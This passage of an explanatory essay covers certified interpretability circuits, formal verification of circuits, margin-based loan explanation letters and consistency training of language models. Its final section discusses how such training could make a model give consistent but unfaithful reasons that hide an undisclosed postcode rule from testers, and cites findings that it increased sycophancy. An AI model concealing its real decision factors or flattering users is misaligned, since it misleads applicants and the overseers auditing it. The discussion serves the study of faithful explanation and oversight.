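| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Components kept (ordinary → certified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% → 34% |
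| Blurred images | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% → 42% |
| Objects in unusual settings | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% → 27% |
| Images chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% → 34% |

On three language tasks with GPT-2 small, ordinary and certified circuits both reached 100 percent on new prompts of the same kind, but the certified ones used 38 to 75 percent fewer edges. On images, a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs did better than the ordinary circuit but clearly worse than the certified one, so averaging alone doesn't explain the gains. On the transformer ViT-B/16, certification changed the best accuracy by only about 2 points.

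The image accuracies are weak evidence of faithfulness. Each circuit is tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100 percent. On the images chosen to fool classifiers, the full model is right 7 percent of the time and the certified circuit 94 percent, so the circuit does not reproduce the model's behaviour on most of them.

Abstaining can also remove what an auditor is looking for. In the circuit for digital watches, the components marked "in" responded to watch faces and dials, while many of those marked "abstain" responded to hands and wrists. An auditor would want to know if the model partly recognises watches by the wrists they are on, so the developer should publish the "abstain" list alongside the circuit.

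Certification takes little extra time if the software stores the scores for each image. In one benchmark, 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a single ordinary circuit. The main drawback is the amount of data it needs, because a larger radius requires deleting more examples. With only 50 images per class, accuracy dropped sharply beyond a radius of about 3 and the procedure abstained on 50 to 75 percent of components. With 500 images, accuracy was steady up to a radius of 11. The image results in the table have a radius of only 1, while the language results have radii from 8 to 59.

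None of this covers a small change to one prompt or photograph whose output someone wants to explain.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do cover small changes to an input, but they certify something different. They take a fixed circuit C and a model G and prove that

‖C(z) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every input z in a region, such as all images within a small distance of a given photograph. To do this, they join the circuit and the model into one network with a shared input, then use verification software to check that the two outputs can never differ by more than δ. The method needs exact verification, which Anani and colleagues say restricts it to small models and datasets.

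Even with this certificate, a search can still find different circuits for neighbouring inputs, because several circuits can pass. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with six components that always outputs its second input. One component does this alone, and two others do it together, so two circuits that share no components both reproduce the output exactly. But if one circuit passes throughout a region, the developer can cite it for every input there, so the explanation doesn't need to flip, at least if it claims only that the cited components are enough to produce the output.

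### Reporting more than one answer

The same idea works for a loan letter. Suppose the lender decides that corrections too small to matter can move any score by up to 0.02. Before the clerk's correction, the scores were 0.40 for income, 0.31 for debt and 0.30 for credit history. Income stays in the top two whatever happens within that margin, and the factors with far lower scores stay out. Debt and credit history could swap places, so the lender reports them as tied:

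*The main reason was your income. Your debt and your credit history also counted against you, about equally.*

After the correction, the credit history score is 0.32 and the letter stays the same. The letter still flips at the edge of the margin, as it would under any rule for ties. Here that edge is a gap of 0.04 between debt and credit history, since each score can move by 0.02. But no factor can go straight from being a definite reason to being omitted, because a definite reason is in the top two for every file within the margin.

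A letter with margins is less decisive, and if many factors are tied, it may be too long to help the applicant. The lender can also abuse the margin. If it allowed for changes of 0.20, it could call almost any set of factors tied, and with a wide enough margin every applicant would get the same letter. The lender should fix the margin in advance, base it on the size of real corrections, and report how often it declares a tie.

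Another option is to print the scores with their uncertainty. *φ-Table* (2025) does this for summaries of a whole model, listing importance scores with how stable they are when the data are resampled. A lender could print a similar table for one applicant, but the uncertainty would have to reflect changes to the applicant's file, since resampling measures a different source of variation.

Fokkema and colleagues suggest offering every workable direction, which does the same for advice on changing a decision. In the x² example, the advice would be "go left" below −0.75, "go either way" from −0.75 to 0.75, and "go right" above that. The set of directions still changes at two points, but only by gaining or losing one, so two people just either side of a point always share at least one workable direction.

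### Training language models to give consistent reasons

A language model writes its own reasons, so its developer can train it to write steadier ones. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training models to be consistent across related inputs. The model answers two related prompts and scores 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. The developer adds the average score, multiplied by a weight λ, to the usual training objective.

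The effect depends on what counts as consistent. If the score only checks that two paraphrases of a loan file produce the same reasons, a model that cites debt in every refusal does perfectly. Pres and colleagues acknowledge such degenerate solutions and recommend combining consistency with ordinary objectives that reward helpful and specific answers. They also warn that too much consistency could make a model rigid on tasks where it should respond to context.

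A better score compares the reasons with the model's behaviour. Pres and colleagues describe one for chain-of-thought. The developer changes the factor cited as decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the reasoning cites debt but the answer is still a refusal after the debt is removed, the model loses a point. Under this score, the model that always cites debt would fail whenever the real reason was something else.

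Even this score can miss an undisclosed influence. Suppose a model refuses applicants whose debt exceeds 40 percent of their income, but lowers the limit to 30 percent in certain postcodes. An applicant from one of those postcodes with debt at 35 percent is told "your debt is too high". Reducing the debt to 25 percent gets the loan approved, so the explanation passes, even though the applicant would also have been approved with the original debt at another address. To catch this, the developer must also change factors that the explanation leaves out.

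Consistency training can make such an omission harder to find. Before training, the model might have mentioned the postcode in one paraphrase out of twenty, and a tester who sampled enough explanations could have noticed the flip and treated it as evidence of the real rule. If training rewards agreement with the usual explanation, that rare mention may disappear while the lower limit remains.

Pres and colleagues accept that a model could settle on a consistent but unfaithful account of itself. They also cite experiments by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. But they expect consistent models to be easier to oversee overall, because a false account is harder to maintain when training and testing compare it with behaviour across many kinds of input. That is plausible for influences the tests vary, but it gives no protection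 against influences nobody thought to vary.
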